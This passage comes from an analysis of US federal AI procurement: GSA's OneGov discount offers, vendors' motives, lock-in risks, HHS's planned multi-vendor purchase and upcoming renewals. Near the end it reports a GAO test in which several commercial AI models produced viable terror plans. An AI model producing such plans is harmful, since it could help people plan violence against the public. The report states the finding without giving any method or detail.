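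The quality of the drafts could easily matter more than any of this. If caseworkers had to correct an extra 2,000 of one model's drafts, at five minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours. At $40 an hour, that would cost about $6,700, more than the two discounted bills combined. An agency should therefore test both models on a few hundred of its own letters and count corrections as well as tokens.

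### What the vendors gain

The first offers brought in almost no money, so the companies must have expected some other benefit, most obviously paying customers later. xAI's offer included an "upgrade path" to Grok subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and security that meets federal and military standards. Microsoft's rising prices for Copilot serve the same purpose.

Some companies can also use a cheap AI product to sell other things. Microsoft made Copilot free only for G5 subscribers and offered 70% off upgrades from the more basic G3 subscription. Google combined Gemini with discounts on its cloud. Amazon's credits help agencies pay to move their systems to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI have fewer other products to sell, which may be one reason they were the first to start charging for use.

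A OneGov offer could also help a company get through security review. FedRAMP gave priority to AI services on the Schedule, and Perplexity was one of only two that had received priority by November 2025. Some states and contractors also ask for FedRAMP authorisation, so it could help a company win customers elsewhere even if its product earns 25 cents from each federal agency.

Government use is also good for a company's reputation. This probably matters more to Anthropic than to its rivals, because the Pentagon dispute worried many of its corporate customers. Anthropic can now tell them that civilian agencies buy Claude under an agreement with GSA.

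The companies may also have wanted political goodwill. In GSA's announcement of the Grok offer, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, mentioned President Trump twice in a short statement. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said his company was proud to support the president's AI plan. These statements are weak evidence of a motive, because companies often praise the government when they sign a contract with it.

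### Does the rivalry help agencies?

GSA argues that more offers mean more choice and better prices. When it announced OpenAI's new agreement in September, its acting purchasing chief, Laura Stanton, invited other AI companies to join so that GSA could "expand choice, increase competition". Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) that the deals gave agencies that had previously had only "early, light contact" with AI a way to buy it for low-risk experiments. Trying several products also helps an agency learn what it needs.

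The early offers support GSA's argument fairly well, since several companies agreed to nearly free trials within weeks of each other. The later offers support it less clearly, because Anthropic announced its discount almost seven weeks after OpenAI's, and it was still ten percentage points smaller. Anthropic's list prices may have been low enough to make up the difference, or it may have known that customers such as HHS wanted to keep Claude anyway.

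The opposing argument is that near-zero prices favour companies that can afford to lose money for a year or more. A smaller competitor may have a better product for a particular job but be unable to sell it for 25 cents. Agencies may have settled on the large companies' products by the time those companies raise prices, which is the lock-in problem that Ask Sage and Jessica Tillipman warned about.

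GSA has brought in some smaller companies. In July 2026, it announced an offer from CORAS, whose software uses AI agents for reporting, analysis and office workflows. CORAS takes 80% off its reporting product and 40% off a more advanced one that helps managers make decisions. In October, GSA signed an agreement with (US)AI, a Maryland company whose name is easily confused with GSA's own USAi platform. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes the agreement as the first of its kind. The company's discounts on software licences and pilots last until 30 September 2028.

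Both companies sell specialised platforms, so they compete only partly with Claude or ChatGPT. But a platform that can run on several models may make it easier for an agency to switch models, because staff can keep the software they know.

Some of the larger companies' terms also make switching easier. Cloud companies often charge customers to move data out, which can discourage them from leaving. Google's offer halves some of these fees, and Microsoft's waives them for its Azure cloud. Lower fees help with moving stored files but do little for a team that has spent a year writing instructions for one chatbot.

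Competition therefore seems to help agencies most when they are choosing their first product, and less once their staff depend on it. Microsoft's approach is a reasonable compromise. Copilot's price rises, but an agency can see the later discounts before it signs, which is close to what Tillipman recommended. Agencies that took the $1 offers, by contrast, learned OpenAI's next price about three weeks before its offer ended, and Anthropic's only four days before.

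### HHS's planned competition

A planned HHS purchase could better test whether companies will compete for a customer that already uses their products. FedScoop reported that it is called the "HHS Enterprise Frontier SI Models and Advanced Features multiple-award BPA". Under a multiple-award blanket purchase agreement (BPA), HHS would sign agreements with more than one company. If it signed with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it could compare them again each time it had new work.

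HHS first asked companies for advice on 8 June 2026, in its *Request for Information*. It asked them to identify anything in its plans for the pilots that might unintentionally limit competition, but gave them only two days to reply. A company that already sold to HHS would have found that deadline easier to meet than one that had to learn about the department first.

Every company in the pilots would have to keep a "Commercial Parity Matrix", a list of features available to commercial customers but not to HHS. According to Washington Technology, HHS wanted new models and features at the same time as commercial customers, and companies would have to explain any delay and say when it would end.

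This requirement could be hard for Anthropic to meet because Claude for Government, though it gets new models quickly, still lacks some of Claude Enterprise's features. OpenAI may find it easier because its main business product, ChatGPT Enterprise, has FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. HHS could use that product for much of its work without waiting for a separate government version. Claude for Government would still have the advantage for high-impact data.

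HHS also asked each company to recommend how the department should make the larger purchase. A company will recommend terms that suit it. Anthropic might favour payment by use, while Microsoft might prefer a subscription for everyone. HHS can reduce this problem by running the pilots in parallel and comparing the companies' advice and its own figures on how much people used each product.

The department also plans enterprise licence agreements, which usually cover a whole organisation and could work against the purpose of having several suppliers. If HHS bought a licence for all its staff from one company, individual offices would have little reason to pay for another company's product, even if the blanket agreement allowed it.

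The October agreement gives HHS a starting point for negotiations. HHS can already buy Claude at 40% off and ChatGPT at 50% off without promising to spend anything, so a company that wants a spending commitment should have to offer better terms. HHS would lose some of that advantage if its interim Claude award lasted too long, because Anthropic would be under less pressure to reach a deal.

In October it was still unclear whether the competition had begun. HHS has options to extend the six-month pilots by up to a year in total. Doing so could delay the larger purchase until well into 2027 and mean that HHS needs Claude under interim arrangements for longer.

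In the meantime, a competitor could challenge the interim award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as Ask Sage did with the $1 agreements. It could argue that other products can do the ordinary chatbot tasks HHS described. HHS's best answer would probably be that it needed only a short contract to avoid an interruption, but that would be less convincing if HHS renewed the contract several times.

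### Safety tests and the next renewals

The GAO has also looked at the safety of the products agencies are buying. FedScoop reported that, according to the GAO, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced viable terror plans in a test. The result is a serious concern about AI models generally, but it gives an agency little reason to choose one of the four over another and doesn't bear directly on whether GSA negotiated a good price.

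The Gemini offer ends on 28 February 2027, Grok's on 14 March and Perplexity's on 31 March. Jennifer Hill, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, will have to replace or extend all three within about a month. If the HHS pilots started in July and ended on schedule in January, the department could be choosing its long-term suppliers just as three of the candidates set new prices for the whole government.
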